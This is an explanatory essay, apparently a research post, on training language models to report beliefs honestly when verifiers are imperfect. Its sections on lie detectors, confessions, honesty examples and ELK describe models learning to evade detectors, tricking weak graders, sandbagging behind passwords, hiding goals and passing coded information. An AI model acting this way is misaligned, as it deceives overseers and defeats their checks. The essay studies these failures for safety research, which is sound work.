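Rewarding consistency can also hide a model's doubt. A model with credences of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 in three years earns the full reward if it always answers "1952", without showing that it thinks 1952 is probably wrong. MASK treats consistent answers as evidence of a belief, so a model trained this way could appear to have firm beliefs where it has none. The reward does have one advantage for someone like Marent, which is that the model loses no reward because the claim about Hungarian is absent from the web, as long as it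 repeats the claim reliably.

### Putting a lie detector in the reward

A detector that reads activations could in principle distinguish a model that believes 1955 from one that merely writes it. But a model rewarded for passing such a detector might learn to evade it. Cundy and Gleave (2025) measured when this happens in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*.

Cundy and Gleave built a set of 65,000 examples, each with background information, a question, and one truthful and one deceptive reply. In one example, the company behind a phone app has an internal record that the app recommended unsuitable content to children, and an executive asks whether anything unusual has happened. The deceptive reply says no. They count a reply as deceptive if the background information directly contradicts it, so the facts are in the prompt and the model doesn't have to remember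 them.

The experiment imitates a developer with two groups of human raters. Cheap raters prefer the deceptive reply unless they are alerted to the deception, and expensive raters recognise it themselves. The researchers trained a simple lie detector on a language model's activations for 5 percent of the examples. A truthful reply then scored 1 point, an undetected lie 2, and a detected lie −1. The simulated raters preferred the higher-scoring reply in each pair, and the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on these preferences.

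If the detector catches a share d of all lies, a lie chosen at random earns

2(1 − d) − d = 2 − 3d

Telling the truth receives a reward of 1, so lying at random yields a higher average reward only if the detector catches less than a third of lies. In the experiment, models learned to lie even when the detector caught far more than that.

| Training method | Lies the detector caught during labelling (%) | Deceptive replies after training (%) |
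|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95 | 8 |
| GRPO | 57 | 93 |
| DPO | 82 | 15 |

With GRPO, deception rose abruptly when the detector caught less than about 70 percent of lies, and most models ended up deceptive in more than 85 percent of replies. They had learned to tell the kinds of lies the detector missed, which earn 2 points no matter how many other lies it catches. A claim verifier that makes systematic mistakes has the same problem.

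When the researchers set the alarm threshold to allow about one false alarm per thousand truthful replies, the detector caught 68 percent of lies. When they allowed one per hundred, it caught 91 percent. A developer who allowed fewer false alarms to save money could therefore end up with a model that had learned to lie.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) was much less prone to this. It trains on a fixed set of preferred and rejected replies, with one pair per question, so the model can't discover from its own replies that a particular wording gets past the detector, as it can with GRPO. The DPO-trained model's deception rate rose somewhat as the detector got worse, but stayed below 25 percent for realistic detectors.

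The KL penalty also helped. With a detector that caught about 70 percent of lies, a strong penalty brought deception close to zero, while a weak one (β below 0.05) led to undetected lies in about 90 percent of replies. At the weakest settings, the replies all followed one vague template that began with a remark about responding cautiously. With the detector that caught 91 percent of lies, β made less difference. The penalty protects honesty only because the model starts out fairly honest. Cundy and Gleave point out that developers of reasoning models are using smaller and smaller values of β.

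In general, a model trained against a detector is more likely to become honest when the detector misses few lies, when training gives the model little chance to search for those lies, and when the model can't move far from an honest starting point. None of these conditions removes the incentive to lie because, as Cundy and Gleave acknowledge, the policy with the highest reward is still to tell the lies that the detector misses.

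The result is limited evidence about hidden beliefs because the detector read the activations of the original model as it processed the reply, not those of the model in training. The trained model would therefore have gained nothing by disguising its internal state, and it evaded detection through its choice of words. A detector that read the trained model directly would prevent this kind of evasion but might lead the model to represent its lies differently, which would be harder to notice. Many of the evasive replies still scored well above truthful ones and just below the detection threshold, so a lower threshold could have caught them, though with more false alarms.

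### Paying for a confession

OpenAI's confession training, published in December 2025, has the model report on its answer without changing how the answer is rewarded. After the model has answered, a fixed prompt asks it to list the instructions and constraints it should have followed, say how well it complied with each, and mention anything it was unsure about. A language model judges the report's accuracy, and the resulting score is used as the reward for the report only, so admitting to a broken rule doesn't lower the reward for the answer.

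The separation matters because a single reward for both the answer and the report would often encourage concealment. If a model earns 1 point for tricking a weak grader and would lose it by admitting the trick, it does best to deny the trick. With separate rewards, it can keep that point and earn another for an accurate admission. It then earns the most by giving whatever answer the first grader scores highest, followed by whatever report the second grader judges accurate. This doesn't improve the answer, but the report may warn the developer about it.

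This could produce honesty in two ways. Training could correct lies that the model would otherwise tell in its reports. It could also teach the model to treat the report as a separate place for honest statements, even when its ordinary answers are dishonest. Some models already use their written reasoning a little like this. They sometimes describe a plan to cheat there but don't mention it in the answer, because training gave them no particular incentive to hide the plan in their reasoning.

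OpenAI's results are encouraging but hard to interpret. GPT-5-Thinking already confessed fairly well before this training, and afterwards it confessed slightly better on most tests of behaviour such as deliberate underperformance. The researchers looked for reports that intentionally left out a fault and found none, either before or after training, so the training may have had no lies to correct. When all the reports in a group are honest, GRPO can only favour those that are more thorough or that match the judge's preferences.

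To guard against the last possibility, the researchers gave the judge a different prompt in the tests, focused on a specific fault. They also noticed that the training judge tended to rate longer confessions more highly, and that on some tests the trained model admitted slightly more often to faults it had not committed. More thorough confessions are useful to a developer, but they don't necessarily show that the model is more honest.

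One experiment comes closer to the situation that confessions are meant for. A model had to write lines with a set number of words, and a weak grader checked them. The grader caught about half of the faulty answers at first, and a smaller share as the model learned to trick it. Meanwhile, the share of faulty answers that the model confessed to rose to 100 percent. The model had learned to deceive one grader and admit it to another, which is what the method is meant to achieve. The researchers didn't repeat the experiment without confession training. They expect that the confessions would not have improved, but a model may also get better at recognising a trick by learning to use it.

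For factual claims, the judge needs a way to tell whether a confession is accurate. Suppose the model writes that Marent joined the water board in 1955 and then confesses that it believes the year was 1952. A judge that searches the web will find 1955 and may well mark the confession as false. The model would then earn more by reporting that its answer was correct. The judge has no better access to the model's belief about a memorised date than the claim verifier did. Confessions about word counts avoid this problem because anyone can check the lines.

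### Honesty by example

Anthropic has compared a wide range of ways to make models honest. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, define a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false, whether or not it means to deceive. They used five settings in which models lie:

- MASK, where the prompt puts pressure on the model to state a falsehood.
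- Multiple-choice questions that the model answers correctly, except when the user seems to want the answer for something harmful.
- A model trained to solve mathematics problems badly unless the prompt contains a password.
- A model trained to follow encrypted instructions and deny that they exist.
- A model trained to pursue a hidden goal and conceal it.

The researchers did not let any method learn from examples of lies in these settings. This restriction makes the comparison relevant to claims nobody can check, because an honesty method is most valuable where a developer has no correct answers to train on.

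The best training method, also one of the simplest, was supervised training on honest replies. The researchers used instructions that would make a model deceptive, such as telling it to play down dangerous faults in customers' cars, and collected honest replies to questions about those instructions. In some examples, the model had already misled a customer about his brakes and then admitted it. This training raised the average honesty rate from 27 to 52 percent, and adding a prompt that asked for complete honesty raised it to 65 percent. Training on ordinary text or code did much less, so the gain didn't come simply from disrupting the models' habit of lying.

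Wang and colleagues also tried to create a separate honest persona, much like the second hope for confessions. A special marker in the prompt was supposed to call up this persona, which would have all the model's knowledge and none of its dishonest habits. It worked no better than general honesty training. The model still sometimes lied when the marker was present, and training the honest persona made the ordinary one more honest too. Giving the honest persona a very different style, or training the ordinary one to lie, didn't keep the two separate either. This is a reason to doubt that confessions will stay honest if the model's answers become much less honest. However, OpenAI trained a stronger model with reinforcement learning, which may make the separation easier to learn.

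Success varied widely. On the model with the hidden goal, honesty training reached only 36 percent, compared with 10 percent for prompting alone. That model may not fully know its own goal, in which case no honesty method could make it report the goal reliably. Similarly, the model in the password setting nearly always gives wrong answers without the password, and it might believe some of them.

Simply asking the model whether a quoted reply of its own contained falsehoods worked surprisingly well for detecting lies. Given one lie and one honest reply, this method ranked them correctly about 82 percent of the time on average, and 88 percent after honesty training. Steering the activations did much worse, and the researchers stopped working on probes after poor early results. A model trained to lie about something in one context usually didn't defend the lie in another. These results give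 some hope of recovering "1952" from a model that writes 1955, as long as training hasn't changed the belief itself.

These methods don't use a reward, so there is no verdict for the model to exploit while it learns. The checker comes in earlier, when someone decides which examples count as honest. A Claude model produced the examples after receiving an extra instruction to be honest, and the prompt plainly showed the dishonesty to be admitted. A model that writes 1955 because it was rewarded thousands of times for giving the most common date has nothing like that in its prompt to admit. Whether honesty about car brakes would extend to that habit is an open question. Wang and colleagues mention that an honest version of a model could help set the model's training reward, but they did not test whether it would stay honest when used this way.

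### Who checks the report

The following table sets out what each method would teach a model that believes 1952 when the web has 1955.

| Method | Checker | What the model learns to do |
|---|---|---|
| Scored confidence, with a claim verifier | The retrieved documents | Answer 1955 and state the chance that the verifier accepts it |
| Consistency | The model's own majority answer | Keep giving the year it gives most often |
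| Lie detector | A classifier trained on labelled examples | Answer 1952, or find a wording of 1955 that the detector misses |
| Confession | A judge of the report | Answer 1955 and report what the judge will believe |
| Honest examples | Whoever selects the examples | Answer 1952, if honesty carries over from other subjects |

The lie detector is the only checker here that tries to detect what the model believes, so it is the only one that could reward the answer 1952 over 1955 when the web supports 1955. It is also the hardest to validate for this purpose, because it might have learned to recognise what is widely believed, a risk that Herrmann and Levinstein describe for probes. In that case it would flag 1952 as a lie.

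The methods may still be more useful together than alone, because they fail in different ways. A misprint that causes a claim verifier to err has no obvious effect on how consistently a model answers, and a developer can easily collect confessions from a model trained in some other way. If a model writes 1955 with high confidence but gives 1952 when asked to check its own work, the developer knows where to look. This works best if the developer keeps at least one check out of the reward, so that the model isn't trained to satisfy it.

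## Questions whose answers no source contains

When the answer to a question is known, researchers can check a model's answer against a better source than the verifier had. But a capable model may work out things that nobody has written down, such as a side effect of a new drug or whether an unproved conjecture is true. No document can confirm these, so the verifier can't reward the model for being right. Whether the model reports what it knows then depends on the habits it learned from questions the verifier could check.

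### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with a vault that guards a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's machinery through sequences of actions that are often too complicated for people to follow. One part, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show after each sequence. The system then carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people.

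In one such sequence, a robber might put a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera and carry off the real one. To predict this video correctly, the predictor must take the screen into account, so in some sense it has information about the theft that the people watching lack. Christiano and colleagues call the task of getting a model to report such facts "eliciting latent knowledge", where "latent" means hidden from the person asking.

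An obvious first attempt is to add a reporter, a part of the network that reads the predictor's internal computations and answers questions in ordinary language. People train the reporter on scenes simple enough that they can be sure what happened, and hope it will also be honest about harder ones. But two very different reporters would answer every training question correctly.

The direct translator finds what the predictor represents about the room and states it in human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the translator checks which point holds the diamond. The human simulator takes only the actions and the predicted video and works out what a person who saw them would conclude. When the screen is good enough to fool people, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe.

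The parts of this story correspond closely to the parts of a verifier reward.

| In the vault | With a claim verifier |
|---|---|
| What the predictor represents about the room | What the model knows about the world |
| The camera's video | The retrieved documents |
| The person who labels the training scenes | The verifier |
| The direct translator | A model that states what it believes |
| The human simulator | A model that states what the verifier will accept |
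| A screen in front of the camera | A misprint on many pages, or a fact that no page mentions |

The comparison is imperfect in two ways. First, the human simulator has the predicted video, while a model writing about Ilse Marent has to guess what the search results contain. Second, the vault's system searches for plans that look good, so it may find the screen because the screen fools people, whereas whoever printed the wrong year for Marent's move to the water board wasn't trying to fool a verifier. Errors in documents are therefore less dangerous than tampering, at least while the model can't influence the documents.

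### Correct feedback and two possible lessons

Theorem 5.1 of Friedl and colleagues states that imitating the verifier is the most rewarding policy if the verifier makes predictable mistakes during training. Their Theorem 5.2 covers a verifier that is right about every training question but wrong about some questions outside the training set. In that case, a training method that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may still produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

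Their example is an agent that learns to judge whether computer code is correct. A human engineer labels the training code, and every label is right. The agent could learn to report whether the code works, or to predict what the engineer would say about it. Both policies are optimal in training. They differ only on code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice, where the first policy reports the fault and the second calls the code correct.

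GRPO can't separate these policies either, because both give the same answers in training and earn the same reward.

The proof compares two goals. Let Y be the true answer and E the evaluator's:

- U pays 1 if the agent gives the most probable value of Y, and 0 otherwise.
- Ũ pays 1 if the agent's answer equals E, and 0 otherwise.

As long as the evaluator makes no mistakes, Ũ and the developers' intended goal have the same optimal policies, so an agent that pursues Ũ everywhere looks perfect in training. On a question the evaluator gets wrong, the agent still scores 1 under Ũ but 0 under the intended goal. Friedl and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its abilities but uses them for a goal that matched the intended one only where the evaluator was right.

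In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, a bidder does best to bid what the object is worth to her, because the winner gets the object. By contrast, a language model gets no reward for an honest answer once it has been released. Training therefore has to leave it with a habit of honesty that continues without reward, including on questions unlike any it was trained on.

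The theorem shows only that training *may* produce the simulator, and gives no probability. Its premise is also strong. By definition, a method is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it might output either one. The premise therefore already implies that the developers can't rule out the simulator, and the theorem adds that correct feedback alone won't let them do so. In practice, every training method makes some policies easier to learn than others, through the network's design, its earlier training and any penalties in the objective. Developers need some reason to think that these factors favour honesty.

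### Whether simplicity favours honesty

Christiano and colleagues argue that a penalty for complexity would favour the direct translator only with some predictors. The translator needs a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms, which may be simpler than the whole model of how people draw conclusions that the human simulator needs. But if the predictor represents the room as atoms, the translator needs a long recipe just to identify a diamond. That recipe grows as the predictor becomes more detailed, while the simulator stays the same size because the people it models don't change.

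They consider a penalty for computing time more promising. The predictor has already computed what happened, so the translator can reuse its results, while the simulator must work through the video from scratch. But if the training scenes are easy to reason about, the simulator needs little extra time. They leave open whether a carefully chosen set of hard scenes could give the translator a lasting advantage.

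The researchers' organisation, the Alignment Research Center, then offered prizes for better ideas. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in prizes and honourable mentions. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives counterexamples to all the main families of proposals, including these four:

| Proposal | Why it might favour the translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise answers that change abruptly when the predictor's state barely changes | A person's conclusion flips once a screen goes up too fast to see, though the events are almost the same | The predictor may store facts as sentences, where adding "not" is a tiny change |
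| Penalise a reporter that someone could easily turn into a model of human behaviour | The human simulator contains such a model | A scrambled version of the simulator would be very hard to adapt |
| Reward answers that help a second AI with its own task | Knowing what is really in the room should be useful | The reporter can pass on information in code, through its wording or its answers to uncheckable questions |
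| Train with a series of more and more careful evaluators | Their judgments approach the truth | The reporter may learn to imitate an evaluator somewhat better than any in training, whom a good enough trick would still fool |

A developer applying the last proposal to factual claims could first use a verifier that reads search snippets, then one that reads whole pages, then one with access to scanned archives. A model might learn from this series to say what is true, or it might learn to say what a slightly larger archive would confirm and still leave out Marent's Hungarian.

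Another proposal is to train a model to be honest early, in the hope, shared by many machine learning researchers, that it will stay honest. A simple predictor has few concepts to translate, so honesty may be the easiest policy to learn at first. Each later improvement in the predictor would then need only a small update to the translator.

The counterexample is a predictor that acquires a second way of thinking alongside the first. In the Game of Life, a simulation in which cells on a grid switch on and off by fixed rules, a predictor can work out the next step cell by cell or by following gliders, which are patterns that travel across the grid. There may be no gradual path from one method to the other. The translator would have to learn to translate the second method all at once, so simulating a human for that method could be easier. The reporter would then be honest about only some of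 the predictor's knowledge. A language model might likewise be honest about facts it remembers but imitate the verifier on facts it infers.

These counterexamples show how a method could fail but don't establish how often it would. The Alignment Research Center wanted a method that works however the predictor is built, so it would reject a proposal over one coherent story of failure. Christiano and colleagues also found it plausible at first sight that training on easy questions would produce an honest reporter.

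The argument from simplicity could support either policy in a language model, because the model may start with some of what each one needs. Ordinary training teaches a model to continue documents, so it already has much of what it needs to guess what a search will return. But Mendozza and Søgaard found that large models also have an internal direction for truth, which a policy of honest reporting could use.

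### What is true and what sounds true

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies which of two such policies language models follow during their original training, using checkpoints (saved copies) of the open model OLMo3. Each prompt contained obviously true or false claims with their labels, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", labelled false. The model then had to label either a truth that sounds false, such as "A day on Mercury is longer than a year there", or a common misconception.

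The labelled examples are all correct, but they fit both the rule "label what is true" and the rule "label what sounds true". This is a small version of the ambiguity in Theorem 5.2.

The model's performance on the surprising claims repeatedly jumped up and down during training and didn't settle on the better rule, while its results on ordinary tests stayed stable. Wen and colleagues found similar jumps in other tasks. In one, a model with 32 billion parameters was given subtraction problems after examples whose answers happened to run 1, 2, 3. It scored 81 percent after 2.17 trillion words and word fragments of training, 0 percent after 2.19 trillion and about 82 percent after 2.21 trillion. Larger models followed the misleading patterns less often, but their performance still jumped on harder tasks.

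This is evidence against relying on ordinary training to favour truth consistently. The evidence is only indirect for verifier rewards, because Wen and colleagues put examples in the prompt and did no reinforcement learning. What sounds true also differs from what a verifier accepts. For example, a web search would easily confirm the claim about Mercury.

One of their results is more hopeful. They used their tests to pick one checkpoint that generalised well and one that did not, then gave both the same further training. After training on mathematics, the better checkpoint scored 36.3 percent on difficult science questions, compared with 29.8 percent for the other. After general training with some safety examples, it resisted 53 percent of attempts to make it continue a harmful answer, compared with 21 percent for the other. Such tests can therefore help a developer choose between agents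 that look equally good in training. Nobody has shown that this method would favour honesty about things no source contains.

### Copernicus and the verifier

A correct claim can contradict every available source. The post *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* imagines someone in 1543 asking LatGPT, a model trained largely on church texts, whether Copernicus is right that the Earth goes round the Sun. It describes three possible responses:

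- The model thinks Copernicus is probably right but expects the clergyman asking to be angry, so it answers that the theory is false.
- The model believes that the theory is false because it contradicts the Pope, and answers accordingly.
- The model reasons that astronomical observations are better evidence than the Pope, and answers that the theory might be true, depending on how well it predicts future observations.

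The first model is dishonest and the second is honest, but a verifier that searched the same church texts would accept their identical answers. It would give the third model no credit for a claim about the Earth's motion, and might well mark the answer as contradicted.

The second model also shows the limits of eliciting latent knowledge. Even a perfect method would get an honest report of a false belief. The post uses "truth-seeking" only for a model's ability to challenge its stored beliefs through reasoning. A verifier reward doesn't encourage this if the reasoning leads to conclusions the documents don't support.

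A designer can't solve the problem by rewarding dissent, because most claims that every source rejects are false. A verifier that only counts agreement can't distinguish Copernicus's claims from a crank's. A prediction that someone can check, such as where a planet will be on a given night, could distinguish them.

### Mathematics that no document confirms

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. They form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If a theorem is new, a search engine can find no page that confirms it, so a retrieval-based verifier would return "no evidence" for both a correct proof and a subtly wrong one.

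When OpenAI shared its model's attempts at ten research problems, it acknowledged that their correctness was hard to establish without experts. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) contrasts such problems with competition mathematics, where checking a short answer is often enough.

Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports from the project's repository that about 42 percent of the main results in the October manuscripts have a formal proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Such a proof is better evidence than a source, and the check does not depend on who wrote it or whether anyone has published the theorem before.

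The other results depend on human readers. OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones, and that OpenAI revised 14 others. The three withdrawals don't establish an error rate for the 722 manuscripts, because few people had read them by then.

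The manuscripts are slow to read. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty in his field and found seven that seemed relevant, only one of which was formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs without a Lean version contain errors, possibly serious ones.

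A formal proof may also fail to match the paper it accompanies. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, together with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then showed that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

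A Lean checker can confirm that a formal statement follows from its assumptions, but not that the statement means what a reader of the paper thinks it means. If developers rewarded a model for passing the checker and also let it write the formal statements, the model could earn credit by proving something easier than what they asked. They could prevent this by setting the formal statement in advance, though people would still have to check that it expresses the right question.

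### Knowledge that comes with a certificate

A formal proof is one kind of certificate, meaning something that makes a claim much easier to check than to discover. Some other kinds of knowledge have certificates too.

| Claim | Possible certificate | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| A new theorem is true | A formal proof | Anyone with the proof checker, once people agree on the formal statement |
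| A program has a bug | An input that makes it fail | Anyone who can run the program |
| A program has no bugs | A formal proof that it meets a written specification | Anyone with a proof checker, if a specification exists |
| An unseen planet exists | Its predicted position | An astronomer with a good telescope |
| Marent joined the water board in 1952 | A reference to the board's annual report | Anyone who can visit the archive |
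| Marent learned Hungarian late in life | A reference to her colleague's memoir | Anyone who can find a copy |
| Marent regretted leaving her first job, but told nobody | None | Nobody |

Neptune is a real example of the planet in the table, which Friedl and colleagues use to illustrate latent knowledge. Astronomers inferred from irregularities in Uranus's orbit that another planet must exist. When they made this claim, no recorded observation could have confirmed it. On the night of 23–24 September 1846, Johann Galle used a telescope to find the planet about one degree from its predicted position.

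Certificates are most useful where finding an answer is hard but checking it is routine. They help less with ordinary facts about the past, for which the only evidence may be a single page or a memory. A model may also be able to state a fact correctly but not identify its source. If asked for a reference to the memoir, it might invent one, although a librarian could detect an invented reference more easily than an invented hobby.

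Rewarding only certified claims would also encourage a model to leave out the rest, as requiring documents for credit does. The lack of a certificate is weak evidence that a claim is false, since there may be a proof nobody has found. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which would show readers how selective the collection is.

### Training on easy questions and testing on hard ones

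For claims without certificates, a developer can train a model on questions that the verifier can settle and hope that honesty carries over. To test this, the developer needs questions that the verifier would get wrong but whose answers someone knows. For example, experienced engineers could spend weeks finding subtle faults in code, then check whether a model trained on simpler code reports them.

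Results from 2025 and 2026 suggest that some honesty carries over to subjects outside the training, but not dependably. Anthropic's training on honest replies made its deceptive test models more honest about other subjects, but much dishonesty remained. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* reports attempts to train models against several related faults, including confirmation bias, inconsistency and repeating common wisdom. In about half of the tests on a fault or subject other than the one trained on, training had no benefit or did harm. None of the training on other measures made forecasts more accurate.

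Debate might let an evaluator settle more questions. Two models argue for different answers, and a judge decides which case is stronger. If one model argues that Marent joined the water board in 1952, it can point to the annual report and explain how the popular pages copied one another. The judge can then look for the report, even if it didn't know the report existed. For the Hungarian, both sides may have no evidence to point to, so the judge would hear only two confident assertions.

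The Alignment Research Center describes a human simulator, a reporter that imitates a person who may already have help from AI assistants and debates, perhaps over many rounds. Better assistance reduces the number of questions the person gets wrong, but the reporter would still fail on the questions that the person still gets wrong.

Some evidence suggests that debate helps a judge evaluate answers. The truth-seeking post compared about a dozen ways to have a language model judge replies to difficult conceptual questions, and one based on debate did notably well. After calibration on three human-labelled examples, its scores correlated at 0.595 with human ratings. The post warns that this agreement might not last if models were trained against the judge. The standard was also human opinion, so the result doesn't show that debate finds the right answer where people would get it wrong.

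### Planted knowledge

Researchers can teach a model something themselves to create questions that no source answers. Friedl and colleagues recommend testing elicitation methods on models with hidden knowledge. They cite *Eliciting latent knowledge from quirky language models* by Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2024), who trained models to make systematic errors in certain contexts. The researchers know the right answer, so they can check whether a method recovers it.

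Because Marent is invented, researchers could use her in an experiment on verifier rewards. They would write a memoir that mentions her Hungarian, train a model on many documents drawn from it, and keep all of those documents out of the verifier's index. They would then train a copy of the model against the verifier on other people's biographies and ask both models about Marent's later life. The original should mention her Hungarian. If the verifier-trained copy doesn't, they could ask further questions to see whether it has lost the fact or learned to leave it out. They could also repeat the experiment with pages in the index that contradict the memoir.

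Slocum and colleagues' work on implanted facts suggests that the first step is feasible, because their models came to treat many false facts much like real knowledge. The main doubt is whether planted knowledge behaves like knowledge a model acquires in other ways. A fact repeated in 40,000 generated documents may be easier to elicit than one the model inferred from scattered clues. Cooney's lie detectors also worked much worse on some models than on others, so a method should succeed on several kinds of planted knowledge before anyone relies on it.

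### Answers that become known later

Researchers can also ask a question whose answer will be published later, record the model's answer and compare the two. Suppose that a new groundwater survey of Graz isn't out yet and every existing source gives 40 million cubic metres, but the model has read enough about rainfall and wells to think that 55 million is more likely. It will say 40 million if it imitates today's documents and 55 million if it reports its own estimate. If the survey then finds 55 million, the researchers will have an answer that no verifier could have given them when they asked the question.

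Forecasting supplies many questions whose answers no source contains yet. In the truth-seeking post's tests, language models had Brier scores between 0.20 and 0.27, where lower is better. Always answering 50 percent scores 0.25, and a human crowd scored 0.15. Reinforcement learning with the Brier score as the reward considerably improved forecasts on similar questions. The model's probabilities matched the outcomes more closely, and it got better at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

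These gains transferred poorly, although the training made models somewhat less likely to choose acceptable answers over accurate ones. Across system prompts, forecasting accuracy did not correlate with accuracy in judging academic papers. So a model that learns to report its real expectations about elections may not do so when asked about a hydrologist's life.

The unverified mathematics could become a similar test. OpenAI has promised to add formal proofs and corrections and to keep earlier versions public. If OpenAI had its model assign a probability that each unverified result is correct now, it could later compare those numbers with what the proof checker and the mathematicians find. Outsiders can't run this test until OpenAI releases the model.

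New evidence about the distant past rarely appears, and a developer can't delay training for decades to wait for it. The questions that do get answered are the ones somebody later chose to investigate. Few of them will concern private habits, forgotten people or events without witnesses, the subjects where a model's unsourced knowledge is hardest to check.

### When many models share one index

A model can also influence the documents that later verifiers retrieve. Suppose that 60 percent of the pages about Marent give 1955 and the rest give 1952. A verifier credits the more common year, and models trained against it always write 1955. If people publish enough of the models' answers to increase the total number of pages by 20 percent a year, 84 percent of the pages will give 1955 after five years. The evidence for 1955 will then appear much stronger in the pages that later verifiers and models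 use, even though it hasn't improved.

This could preserve errors that would otherwise disappear. In Krestnikov's experiments, small models preferred a false rule more strongly the more it outnumbered the correct one in their training data. If several developers use the same search engine, their models will also tend to make the same mistakes. Agreement between the models would be falsely reassuring, because it would show little more than that they match the same index. If each model stated its own estimate, some might still write 1952, which would give a careful reader a reason to check.

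Somebody also has to decide which documents the index includes, how to rank them and what to do with a claim that contradicts them. For a training reward, the developer and the company that runs the search engine make most of these decisions. Evans and colleagues would prefer institutions that evaluate AI systems before and after release. They warn that political interests could capture such institutions and use them for censorship and propaganda.

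"Truthful AI" proposes a ban on negligent falsehoods that depends on what evaluators think is likely to be false. An evaluator in 1543 would probably have applied it to "the Earth goes round the Sun". But the proposal allows suitable caveats, so a model could still have said that the claim "might be true, depending on future observations". A verifier reward could do the same by not penalizing a contradicted claim if the model admits that most sources disagree and gives its reasons. A model could abuse this by hedging every falsehood, so the rule would work best for claims that someone can eventually test.

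Even in mathematics, not everyone can always check a claim. In late October 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had proved part of another famous problem, the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. Hindustan Times reports that a committee of five physicists has the 1,147-page proof and wants to be convinced it is correct before releasing it. Anyone can run a published Lean proof through the checker, but other mathematicians can't judge this proof until the committee releases it.
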